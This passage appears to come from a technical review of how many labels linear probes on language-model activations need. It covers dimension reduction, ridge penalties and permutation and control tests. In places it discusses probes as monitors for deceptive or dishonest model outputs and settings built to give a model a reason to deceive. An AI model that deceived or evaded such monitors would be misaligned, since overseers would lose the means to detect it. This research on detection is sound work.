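| High-stakes | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Instruction following | 11 | 117 | 67% |

With examples of the right kind, probes learned almost equally fast for all three concepts. The concepts differed in how much examples of other kinds helped. A conversation about a medical procedure helps a probe recognise a high-stakes conversation with a chatbot, but an unjustified refusal does little to help it recognise a contradicted document. For instruction following, it took about five examples from the mixture to match one of the right kind, compared with the six it would have taken if the six kinds had not helped each other at all.

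This lack of transfer accounts for about 79% of the gap between instruction following and the other two concepts, measured on a log scale. On real conversations it accounts for 66%, with a range of 53% to 77% depending on which evaluation set Checkervarty leaves out.

The class-mean directions for different kinds are nearly orthogonal under all three concepts, so the angles between them would not have revealed the difference. The direction for one high-stakes kind still ranks the others with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for instruction following.

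*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes for truthfulness on many datasets at once and found that 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The paper's explanation is that linear probes need little data. Linearity alone can't be the reason, because a linear probe with thousands of weights can fit any labels on a few hundred points. A likelier reason is that ten examples from each dataset already cover all the kinds of statement in the training data. Checkervarty notes that adding more datasets kept improving the probe. Ten examples from each of eighty datasets would probably train a much better probe for truthfulness in general than 800 examples from one dataset.

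Researchers can estimate how much the kinds overlap before they decide how much data to collect. They train a probe on one kind, score it on the others, and call the resulting AUROC $T$. For a concept with $J$ kinds, Checkervarty estimates that the half-gain size of the mixture exceeds that of a single kind by a factor of

$$1 + 2(J-1)(1-T).$$

The factor is 1 when transfer is perfect ($T = 1$) and $J$ when transfer is at chance ($T = 0.5$). On real instruction-following data, $T$ was 0.59, so the factor is 5.1. Multiplying this by the 17 examples for a single kind gives a prediction of 87 examples, compared with a measured 75. Across all concepts, the rule's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured ratio on 12 of 14 evaluation sets with real data, but on only 8 of 13 with synthetic data. The rule also requires a correct list of the kinds, and three concepts are a small basis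 for a general rule.

### Few positives and many negatives

A laboratory that monitors its models for deception may have thousands of records of normal behaviour and only a handful of incidents. Tyagi and Heimersheim, in work first presented at a 2025 workshop, studied whether the extra negatives are useful. One task was to detect spam among Enron emails from layer 20 activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives. The other was to detect dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark from layer 50 activations of Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negatives. For each number of positives, they compared training on all the negatives with training on an equal number of each class. They repeated everything with ten random seeds and tested on balanced data.

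The gains from using all the negatives, averaged over the five best probe designs, were:

| Test data | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

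The formula for effective sample size implies that adding negatives to a balanced sample can at most double its effective size. With 1 to 10 positives, the learning curve is steep, so doubling helps noticeably. With 100 positives, the extra negatives still nearly double the effective size, from 200 to 378, but the curve is probably so flat by then that AUROC hardly changes. Recall at a low false-positive rate still improved a little, so measuring only AUROC can miss a gain that matters for a monitor.

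The rows for text messages show how the probes trained on email did on a different kind of spam. The benefit of extra negatives was unclear with few positives, and with 50 to 150 positives they made the probes slightly worse. A probe trained on thousands of legitimate emails may learn to recognize office email, which is of little use for text messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim picked the five probe designs by their AUROC with 1 to 10 positive examples, so someone who commits to one design in advance may see a different gain. They also trained spam probes on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though not with every increase in size.

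### Generated examples

When positive examples are scarce, a language model can generate more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it for new ones. For the five best probe designs, adding one generated email per real one helped most. This raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Averaged over all 13 designs, two generated emails per real one worked best.

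Increasing the number of emails to ten or twenty times the original lowered performance on average, especially when the probe started from very few real emails. Many of the generated emails resembled one another, and near-copies don't add independent examples. Performance dropped sharply for a probe that compares each activation with the average of each class. A cluster of similar emails can skew the positive average, which could also harm class-mean probes.

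*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used a training set generated entirely by GPT-4o. Simply asking for high-stakes and low-stakes examples produced text that relied too heavily on particular words, which a probe could learn instead of the concept. The researchers therefore changed how they generated the data and tested their probes on external datasets that differ considerably from the training data. According to Checkervarty, the point at which more data stopped improving those probes depended on the probe design and on how much of the training data came from the target distribution.

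Checkervarty's comparison of prompts suggests that generating better examples raises the level a probe reaches more than it speeds up learning. For instruction following, the detailed prompt beat the general one by 0.14 to 0.18 at 590 examples with three of the four generators. Prompts that a language model wrote after seeing real examples changed the final level by up to 0.23, but changed the half-gain size by a factor of less than 1.2. One exception was a prompt written for a single evaluation set, which reduced the median half-gain size for instruction following from about 100 to 38.

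About 100 generated examples per class has become a common choice. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) used roughly that many conversations from GPT-4o to train probes on layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B (width 3,072). The probes predict whether a persuasion attempt succeeds, which rhetorical strategy the persuader uses, and the personality of the person being persuaded. On 186 conversations from another synthetic dataset, the success probe ranked every successful conversation above every unsuccessful one when given all but the last turn. On 401 conversations about donating to charity, most of them between humans, it performed less well, and its performance peaked around the middle of the conversation. For personality, the probes did not consistently beat asking a language model.

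The researchers support their claim that 100 conversations per class are enough by showing that training converges within a few passes over the data. This shows that the optimiser had finished, but not that more conversations would have made no difference. Most of the original conversations were also successful, so the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to write additional unsuccessful ones, and a probe could gain some of its evaluation score by detecting machine-written text.

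### Alternatives to more labels

A probe might need fewer labels if it were trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of on raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. If one of them matches the property being probed, a few labels should be enough to identify it.

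Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features improve probing on 113 binary classification datasets, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. At each of 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression after PCA. They then added probes on sparse autoencoder features to the options and chose again. On average, adding these probes brought no meaningful improvement at any training size, or when the share of positives was varied from 5% to 95%. The autoencoder probes were chosen for up to 40 of the 113 datasets, but they were no better on the test data.

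This is the broadest study of probing with few labels, and its test sets are large, averaging 1,945 examples. It compares methods at each training-set size, so it doesn't establish a single number of labels that is enough. But its results suggest that a large dictionary of features learned without labels is not a substitute for labels.

Changing the prompt seems more promising. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained probes on GPT-4o activations to detect harassment, violence, incorrect answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Their method, prompted probing, surrounds the passage with a question, such as whether it contains violence, and probes the activations at the point where the model is about to answer. They found that this beats probing the passage alone, particularly when training data are limited,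 and recommend it for its data efficiency.

A plausible reason is that the question makes the model compute the property explicitly, which would increase the separation $s$. In the equal-noise model, raising $s$ from 1 to 2 cut the number of labels needed to about an eighth, so a modest increase could save many labels. But the model has to process the passage again with the question, whereas an ordinary probe reuses existing activations.

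A model that is already processing a question can also answer it, which requires no training labels. Tillman and Mossing found that asking the model directly is a reasonable baseline and that probes can beat it substantially given enough training data. A researcher with only a handful of labels should therefore compare the probe with the model's own answer before relying on the probe.

### What the curves leave out

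These experiments mostly cover properties that researchers had reason to expect a probe to find. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. The study of high-stakes interactions discarded ambiguous examples, and Checkervarty kept a pair of instruction-following replies only if two language-model judges agreed with both labels. The median half-gain sizes also leave out 68 curves that never rose appreciably, 49 of them for instruction following. Someone whose probe scores 0.55 with 100 labels therefore cannot tell from the published curves whether 1,000 labels would improve the score or whether the network does not encode the property linearly.

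Several of the studies also use many more labels than they count on the horizontal axis. Checkervarty decides when to stop training using hundreds of labelled conversations from the same sources as the evaluation data, which also steers the probe towards the distribution it will be tested on. Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set, but they took their choice of layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from Kantamneni and colleagues, who had compared layers using their large collection of datasets. A team with 80 labels for an unfamiliar property and an unfamiliar model has no extra labels like these to draw on.

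The curves are averages over several training sets, so a team with only one training set may get a different result. For Checkervarty's curves, the standard error of the gain between neighbouring sizes is 0.005 to 0.01 over eight draws. This implies that a probe trained on a single set typically scores 0.01 to 0.02 above or below the average curve, when its scores are averaged over the evaluation sets for a concept. Scores on any one evaluation set vary more.

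A probe's direction can keep changing as labels are added, even after its AUROC levels off, so steering a model along that direction may take many more labels than the AUROC curve suggests.

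## Comparison experiments: principal components, ridge penalties and class means

A learning curve for one kind of probe doesn't show whether another kind would have done better with the same labels. Several recent studies compare methods directly, but those that vary the number of principal components hold the ridge penalty fixed, and the most careful comparison of penalties does not include PCA. So we still don't know whether PCA helps once the penalty is well chosen.

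### Components against full width in Pythia

*Optimal Representation Size* tested its theory on Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512. The probes used the final layer's activation at the last token to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. The researchers used ten training set sizes, from 100 to 67,349 sentences, and 14 values of $m$, from 2 to 512. They repeated this with six random seeds and ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of its training.

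They fitted the components either on up to 102,400 sequences of pretraining text or on the labelled sentences themselves. With 2,000 labels and components from pretraining text, an intermediate number of components $m$ gave the best accuracy, and models that had trained for longer did best with a smaller $m$. With the largest training sets, accuracy kept rising with $m$, so little or no compression was best. At around 100 labels, the best $m$ was high again.

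The researchers treat the training step as a stand-in for the amount of unlabelled data, but it is an imperfect one. From step 128 onwards, every checkpoint had the same 102,400 sequences for PCA, so differences between the later checkpoints come from changes in the network's activations, not from better estimates of the components. Those differences still matter to someone choosing $m$, but they don't show how much unlabelled text PCA needs.

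They also report that probes with a tuned $m$ consistently match or beat probes at full width. However, for each seed, they chose the $m$ with the highest accuracy on 872 validation sentences and reported that same accuracy. Full width was one of the options, so this result was almost inevitable.

By a rough calculation, the bias could be one to two percentage points. At 80% accuracy, a score on 872 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If all 14 values of $m$ were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would appear 2.3 points better than the average. The probes share test sentences, so their errors are correlated, and a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the bias to about one point. Averaging over seeds does not remove the bias, because the best $m$ is selected separately for each seed.

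The full-width probe was also at a disadvantage because every probe used the same untuned weight decay of 0.0001, which is a weak ridge penalty. Early stopping also restrained the weights, but its settings were the same for every probe too. A better penalty might therefore have given the full-width probe some of the benefit that came from PCA.

### Nine tasks and noisy labels

The researchers extended the experiment to nine tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding datasets, and to Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. The table gives the average best $m$ for six of the tasks, over all checkpoints, training sizes and seeds:

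| Task | 70M, components from task text | 70M, from pretraining text | 410M, from task text | 410M, from pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 364 | 432 | 672 | 839 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 273 | 327 | 428 | 602 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 221 | 276 | 366 | 585 |
| RTE (a smaller dataset like MNLI) | 113 | 128 | 162 | 262 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 17 | 14 | 65 | 61 |
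| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 8 | 12 | 8 | 9 |

For most tasks, components from pretraining text required a larger $m$ than components from the task's own text. One reason may be that the top components of general text contain less of the property. Another is that $n$ labelled examples provide at most $n-1$ components, which limits the average $m$ when the training set is small.

The low values for CoLA and WNLI may not mean that these properties occupy a few directions, because the researchers recorded the smallest $m$ when several tied. About 70% of the sentences in CoLA are grammatical, so a probe that learns nothing can score about 70% at every $m$, and the researchers would record the smallest value, 2, as the best. They regard WNLI as unreliable because it has only 634 training examples and its validation set often repeats training sentences with the opposite label.

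They then tested the prediction that noisier labels favour fewer components. They replaced up to 80% of the training labels with random ones and left the validation labels unchanged. With components from task text, the average best $m$ fell from 185 to 98 for the smaller model and from 321 to 147 for the larger one.

These falls agree with the theory, but part of them may have another explanation. Noise flattens the accuracy curve, and on a flat curve the best $m$ is close to a random pick from the values tested. The SST-2 experiment tested 14 values of $m$, spaced roughly evenly on a log scale, with an average of 105. An average that started at 185 would therefore fall towards 105 even if noise had no effect on how many components are useful. An average that started very low would rise, as it did for WNLI, from 8 to 35. Reporting how much accuracy each probe lost by using the wrong $m$ would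 separate the two explanations.

### The return to high dimension at 100 labels

According to the theory, keeping nearly all components can be best when data are scarce, because PCA cannot find the useful directions. This does not apply to the result at 100 labels, because only the labels were scarce. PCA had about 200 unlabelled sequences per dimension at all but the earliest checkpoints.

The researchers suggest instead that sentiment is weakly aligned with the dominant directions of pretraining text. Their own formulas let us check whether this is enough. Take the model with one strong direction and unlimited unlabelled data, and let $B$ be the squared length of the signal outside that direction and $\eta^2$ the variance of the label noise. With fewer labels than dimensions, a probe with $m > n$ can beat a probe on the strong direction alone only if

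$$\frac{B}{\eta^2} > \frac{d}{d-n}.$$

For $d = 512$ and $n = 100$, the ratio $B/\eta^2$ has to exceed 1.24. When there are more labels than dimensions, full width is best if $n > d(1 + \eta^2/B)$. Together, these conditions imply that full width is best at every label count above $2d - 100 = 924$. This contradicts the experiment, in which compression was best at 2,000 labels.

So weak alignment can explain the result at 100 labels, but in this model it would also make full width best at 2,000, which means the one-direction theory does not account for the pattern. This mismatch does not refute the theory in general, because real activations have many directions of unequal variance and the probes used logistic loss with early stopping instead of unpenalised least squares.

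Instability may explain some of it. According to the paper's appendix, the best $m$ varied more between runs at the smallest training sizes. The plotted value is the average of the best $m$ from six seeds, so a single outlier can dominate it. If the best $m$ is 25 for five seeds and 512 for the sixth, the average is 106. The finding is therefore weak evidence that someone with 100 labels should keep every component, and stronger evidence that 100 labels are too few to determine the best number.

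### Tuned ridge, fixed ridge and class means

Gao and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, but it did not include PCA. They used six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and six human-written datasets. They trained probes at every layer, chose the layer and the penalty on validation data, and measured accuracy on separate test data over five random splits.

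Their main probe is logistic regression with a ridge penalty tuned on validation accuracy. One alternative used a fixed penalty. In a loss that averages over examples, they set its strength to $1/n$, which is the same as the default setting ($C = 1$) in the popular software library scikit-learn. Another was a class-mean probe with the threshold halfway between the classes. Averaging their results over the six models gives these test accuracies at the chosen layer:

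| Dataset | Tuned ridge | Fixed ridge | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (true and false statements) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| STSA (film-review sentiment) | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| Sarcasm (headlines) | 92.7% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| CounterFact (factual claims) | 84.3% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 76.1% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| Common | 73.4% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| All six | 86.6% | 83.6% | 82.7% |

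Tuning the ridge penalty made no difference on Cities, where every method was nearly perfect, but raised scores by about six points on the two hardest datasets. On Common, ridge with the fixed default penalty did worse than the class-mean probe. A very strong penalty pushes a ridge probe towards the class-mean direction, so this suggests that the default was much too weak there. On Sarcasm, the class-mean probe scored six points below tuned ridge, presumably because the best direction had to correct for correlations between features.

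The gap between ridge and class means partly reflects how the probes were set up and scored. The ridge probes used standardised coordinates, while the class-mean probe used raw ones, where a few high-variance coordinates can dominate. A badly placed threshold also lowers accuracy but would not affect AUROC.

The default penalty matters because many people use it without thinking about it. A researcher who compares PCA with a default logistic probe could see a gain of several points that has little to do with principal components. The Pythia experiments used an even weaker penalty, a weight decay of 0.0001. Nominally, this is at least five times weaker than the scikit-learn default at 2,000 labels and 100 times weaker at 100 labels. The comparison is rough because the effect of a penalty also depends on the scale of the activations.

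The penalty does not always matter this much. A far weaker penalty barely lowered the AUROC of Sun and colleagues' tool-use probes. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different measures, since a weak penalty can reduce accuracy more than it harms the ranking of examples, which is what AUROC measures.

More elaborate methods did not help much. Gao and colleagues also tested xRFM, a nonlinear method that uses the labels to learn which directions of the activation matter. Its average accuracy at the chosen layer was 86.4%, slightly below tuned ridge, and the two methods were almost equal when averaged over all layers. The Gaussian concept subspace method, which models a concept as a distribution over many directions, scored 84.9%.

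The accuracy comparison uses one training size per dataset, so it cannot show which method is best with 50 or 100 labels. In theory, class means should do relatively better with so few labels. Choosing a penalty on validation data would also be far less reliable with 50 labels.

### Direction stability

Gao and colleagues ran their stability test, which drops a random 20% of the examples before each refit, on three of the models and all six datasets, covering 768 combinations of layer, model and dataset. The median average cosine was 0.90 for tuned ridge and 0.81 for fixed ridge. Tuned ridge was more stable than fixed ridge in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Class means were more stable on average than either form of ridge.

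The training sets overlap heavily, so these numbers need a baseline other than zero. In the equal-noise model, let $x = d/(ns^2)$ be the ratio of noise to signal in a class-mean direction trained on the full sample. When each run drops 20% of the examples, the cosine between two runs is about

$$\frac{1+x}{1+1.25x}.$$

As the signal vanishes, $x$ grows without limit and the cosine approaches 0.80, so a class-mean probe trained on pure noise would still score about 0.80 on this test. A score of 0.90 corresponds to $x = 0.8$, at which probes trained on separate samples would have a cosine of only 0.56.

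Logistic probes can fall below that floor because they depend more heavily on a few examples near the boundary, and the tuned version also reselects its penalty each time. So fixed ridge can score 0.81 without its directions being noise, and its accuracy shows that they aren't. But the difference between 0.81 and 0.90 may matter much more than it appears to.

Class means had the most stable directions of the three methods but the lowest average accuracy, so stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Averaging reliably returns the same direction even if a different one separates the classes better.

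Gao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for steering. However, they measured success by the probe's own output and chose the strength of each intervention to push that output past a target, so almost any direction would pass. They also had a language model judge text from 300 steered runs, without telling it which method had produced each text. Tuned ridge changed the sentiment more strongly than the Gaussian concept subspace, with similar text quality. This result is better evidence for the direction, but it does not compare tuned ridge with class means.

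### How researchers choose the number of components

Researchers who aren't studying $m$ itself usually pick a round number and check that nearby values give similar results. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, keeps 16 components. His probes predict whether a model will refuse an unanswerable question or confabulate, that is, give a confident wrong answer. He had 549 such examples for Qwen3-1.7B, which has a width of 2,048. He fitted the scaling and the PCA on the training folds only, so neither used the test examples.

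Kazei then tried 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 components. For every property he tested, the best accuracy across layers varied by at most five percentage points. Refusal seems to lie mostly in high-variance directions, since two principal components gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing the larger class.

A five-point band is narrow enough for some of Kazei's conclusions but not for others. On Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal probe beat the best predictor based on the question alone by 7.4 points. For predicting whether an answer would be correct, the margin was only 2.4 points, so the choice of $m$ could matter as much as the effect. He treats that smaller margin as within the noise and does not rely on it. The sweep stops at $m = 64$, so it doesn't show how a full-width probe would have done. If part of a property lies in the hundredth component, every probe in the sweep misses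 it, even if their scores agree.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* keeps 64 principal components for models that are 5,120 and 8,192 wide, with a separate PCA for each combination of dataset, model and input format. In its comparison with full width, reducing to 64 components changed the AUROC of class-mean probes by less than one percentage point at every layer.

Theory predicts this result for class means, but the result is weak evidence about logistic probes, which can give low-variance directions much more weight. The researchers also point out that the 64th component explains well under 1% of the variance, but low-variance components can still matter, as they did in Jolliffe's cloud-height data.

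Within those 64 components, the trained probes beat class means on a dataset with 3,200 training examples, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 compared with about 0.8. On a dataset with 384 training examples, the probes were only slightly better. We would expect this pattern from Ng and Jordan's results, but the datasets also differ in source and style, so sample size may not be the only reason.

Class-mean and logistic probes can have different directions even when both classify well. In Kazei's refusal data, the class-mean direction is 63 degrees from the direction of the 16-component logistic probe. Projecting onto the top two principal components preserves 96% of the class-mean direction's length, but only 47% of the logistic direction's. So a class-mean probe can still work when $m$ is very small, but such a small $m$ might remove directions that a logistic probe uses.

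Truncation may matter more for steering than for classification. Kazei compared the probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder feature that corresponds to the opening words of a refusal. No direction within the 16 components has a cosine above 0.37 with that feature. This did not hurt classification, since mixing the feature into the probe did not improve its AUROC of 0.944. But when he pushed activations by 0.3 times their length, the feature turned 91% of wrong answers into refusal openings and the probe direction only 35%. A direction he optimised for this purpose reached 100%. Kazei did not test a full-width probe, so the probe may steer less well because it was trained to classify, not because of PCA.

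Kantamneni and colleagues also included logistic regression after PCA in their study of 113 datasets. But their main result is for whichever method scored best on the validation data, so it does not show what PCA adds to a tuned ridge probe.

### Using labels to choose the directions

PCA ignores the labels. An alternative is to choose directions that predict them. If only one direction is kept, the one whose projection has the greatest covariance with the labels is the class-mean direction, so a class-mean probe already uses the labels to reduce the data to one dimension.

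A larger reduction makes more sense when labels are plentiful for one kind of data and scarce for another. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this case. It uses a large labelled source dataset to learn several orthogonal directions that each predict the source labels, then trains a linear classifier on those few projections with a small number of labels from the target data. It learns several directions because the best one on the source data may rely on a cue that fails on the target. On image datasets with few target labels, Chen, Lee and colleagues reported gains of 5–15% over standard linear probing and other earlier methods.

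This does not apply directly to someone with 200 labels and no related dataset. If the same 200 labels are used to choose the directions and fit the probe, the first step can overfit as badly as an ordinary probe. In the closest test on language models, Gao and colleagues' benchmark, xRFM used the labels to learn which directions mattered, but this gave no average advantage over a tuned penalty. However, the benchmark had no shift between source and target data, and *Project and Probe* should help most when there is one.

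### Reduce first or penalise

The best argument for reducing dimension first is that unlabelled text is very easy to get. PCA on thousands of unlabelled activations provides information about their covariance that 100 labelled examples can't. If the property lies in a few high-variance directions, truncation can beat the best ridge penalty by a wide margin, as in the example from Dhillon and colleagues. A researcher who knows from related properties that 64 components are enough also doesn't need to use scarce labels to choose the number.

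A ridge penalty assumes less about which directions matter than PCA does. It shrinks weak directions without deleting them, so the probe can still pick up a low-variance property as labels accumulate. PCA on the labelled examples can help a ridge probe only by discarding components. The benefit of a tuned penalty also has better support, because Gao and colleagues measured it on test data they had not used to choose the penalty. For now, I would trust a tuned penalty at full width more than any fixed number of components.

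 Nobody has yet run the experiment that would test that judgement.

The experiment would tune both methods by the same nested validation at each number of labels. A researcher would start with a large labelled dataset, set aside several thousand test examples, and draw training sets of 25, 50, 100 and so on up to several thousand. Cross-validation within each training set would choose the settings, and the test examples would only score the result. At each size, the comparison needs at least these probes:

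- class means, with no settings to tune
- ridge at full width, with $\lambda$ tuned
- PCA with $m$ tuned and almost no penalty
- PCA with both $m$ and $\lambda$ tuned
- PCA with $m$ and $\lambda$ fixed in advance from other properties

The last probe matters because tuning is unreliable with few labels. If two settings disagree on 10 of 100 validation examples, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about three percentage points. A sensible setting taken from other datasets could easily beat one chosen on such noisy evidence.

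The experiment should compute the principal components from the labelled examples in one version and from a large unlabelled sample in another. In the second version, PCA uses information that ordinary ridge does not. A fair comparison would add a ridge probe that uses the same unlabelled sample, with a penalty that rises smoothly as a component's variance falls. Any remaining advantage for PCA would come from its sharp cutoff between kept and dropped components.

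The properties should include some that probably have low variance, such as rare behaviours, and some tests should use a different kind of data from the training set. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) provide a suitable design in *The Point of No Return*. They built five situations that give a language model a reason to deceive, including a card game and a used-car sale, and trained predictors on four before testing them on the fifth. This design would show whether components fitted on four situations leave out directions needed for the fifth.

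If PCA helps only by constraining the weights, it should beat a weakly penalised probe but match tuned ridge at every label count. If discarding directions also helps in itself, PCA with both settings tuned should beat tuned ridge when labels are few and the property has high variance. This advantage should shrink as labels are added, and for low-variance properties PCA with a small fixed $m$ should eventually do worse than tuned ridge.

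## Control experiments: random labels, untrained networks and code length

A probe can score higher than every other probe in a fair comparison and still be poor evidence about the network. Its score may come from luck, from memorising individual words, or from information that was already easy to extract from the input. Researchers test these explanations by changing the labels or the network and measuring again.

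### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how well the same procedure would score if the labels had nothing to do with the activations:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels across all the examples. Each class keeps its size, but the labels lose any link with the activations.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled labels, including PCA and the choice of layer, $m$ and penalty, and score the probe against the shuffled held-out labels.
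4. Do this for $w$ different shuffles and count the number, $b$, that score at least as well as the real labels.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{w+1}.$$

If 3 of 99 shuffles match or beat the real score, then $p = 4/100 = 0.04$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which this formula is exact. One is that the shuffled labellings all differ from one another and from the real one.

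The ones added to $b$ and $w$ count the real labelling as one of the arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/(w+1)$. That is 0.05 with 19 shuffles, 0.01 with 99 and 0.001 with 999. Some software computes $b/w$ instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2016), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, estimate that most published p-values from permutation tests are too small by about $1/w$. In very small datasets, the number of distinct arrangements also limits $p$. Three positive and three negative examples have only 20 arrangements, so $p$ cannot go below 0.05.

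People often skip part of step 3. PCA gives the same components after every shuffle if the examples it uses stay the same, but the best number of components to keep may change, and so may the best layer. If a researcher picks the best of 80 layers with the real labels and then tests only that layer with shuffled ones, only the real score benefits from the choice. Repeating everything for each shuffle is usually practical, because the network's activations stay the same and only the probe needs refitting.

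The shuffle also has to keep the labels of related examples together. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a state along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. Its control gives each sequence the complete run of labels from another sequence, which preserves any tendency for certain labels to occur at certain positions. On a bracket-matching task, probes trained on the real labels scored 100% and those trained on shuffled labels scored about 24%, which is what position alone would give. The study used only ten shuffles, which cannot give a p-value below 0.09, but a gap that large is still convincing.

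A low p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for the score, but it doesn't show that the probe is good or that it detects the intended property. If all the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, a probe that detects only length will also get a low p-value.

Restricting how labels are shuffled can control for one suspected cue at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help it answer correctly when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed the control probes in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC gap of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and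 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The control probes reused the penalties chosen for the real ones, which may have widened the gap slightly.

Held-out accuracy on shuffled labels is also a poor measure of memorisation. By Cover's theorem, a wide enough probe can fit any shuffled training set perfectly, but its held-out accuracy will still be around 50% for two balanced classes.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed random labels that a probe can learn from training data and apply to test data. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence to one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" is tagged as an adverb in the training sentences, it is also tagged as an adverb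 in the test sentences. A probe that memorises this tag will therefore label "dog" correctly in new sentences, but it can only guess the tags of words it has never seen.

They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real task but is bad at memorising arbitrary tags. They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, using 39,832 sentences:

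| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags but 21.6 points better on random ones. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, probably because frequent words make up much of the text, and a probe with 1,024 inputs and 45 outputs has enough weights to memorise the tags of many of these words.

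A probe restricted to rank 10 first reduces each activation to ten numbers, then computes all 45 scores from them. This restriction hardly affected the real task but made memorisation harder. It resembles keeping ten principal components, except that training uses the labels to choose the ten directions. The result does not carry over directly to yes/no probes, which have a single weight vector and so already reduce each activation to one number.

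Hewitt and Liang also cut the training set to about 4,000 and 400 sentences. For part-of-speech tagging, this raised selectivity, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than to memorise random ones. But on the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the smaller training sets substantially lowered accuracy on the real labels. A suitable ridge-type penalty helped on both tasks. Dropout, which randomly sets some inputs to zero during training, did not reliably help nonlinear probes. It was then the most popular way to constrain probes.

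Selectivity depends on how hard the control task is, so values from different tasks are not comparable. The control for grammatical dependence gave each word type one of only three rules, such as "attach to the first word". The probe with one hidden layer did better on this control than on the real task, so its selectivity was −0.7.

Researchers also disagree about what the control measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts a language model, which scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags. It was the least selective probe in the paper by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Each word always gets the same random tag, so a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their tags easy to learn. Selectivity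 therefore depends on both the probe and the representation.

Control tasks need something that recurs in both the training and the test data. A dataset in which every statement is unique has no equivalent of a word type, but a researcher could give each city or topic a random label. Similarly, the study of chain-of-thought states gives all states at the same position the same random label. High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe succeeds by memorising a label for each city, topic or position, but other cues, such as style or length, could still explain its score.

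### Untrained networks

To test whether the network learned anything about a property during training, researchers can keep the real labels and replace the network with one with random weights.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one word at a time. They trained classifiers with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech from the activations, using 100%, 10% or 1% of the labelled sentences. These are the accuracies for the first LSTM layer, next to a baseline that ignores the network and gives each word its most frequent tag:

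| Share of labelled sentences | Language model | Untrained network | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.0% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

Training the network seems to add only 3 percentage points to probe accuracy when the probe uses all the labels, but 20 points when it uses 1% of them, roughly 400 sentences. On a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags, the gap grew from 8 points with all the labels to 23 with 1%. A second untrained network gave nearly the same results.

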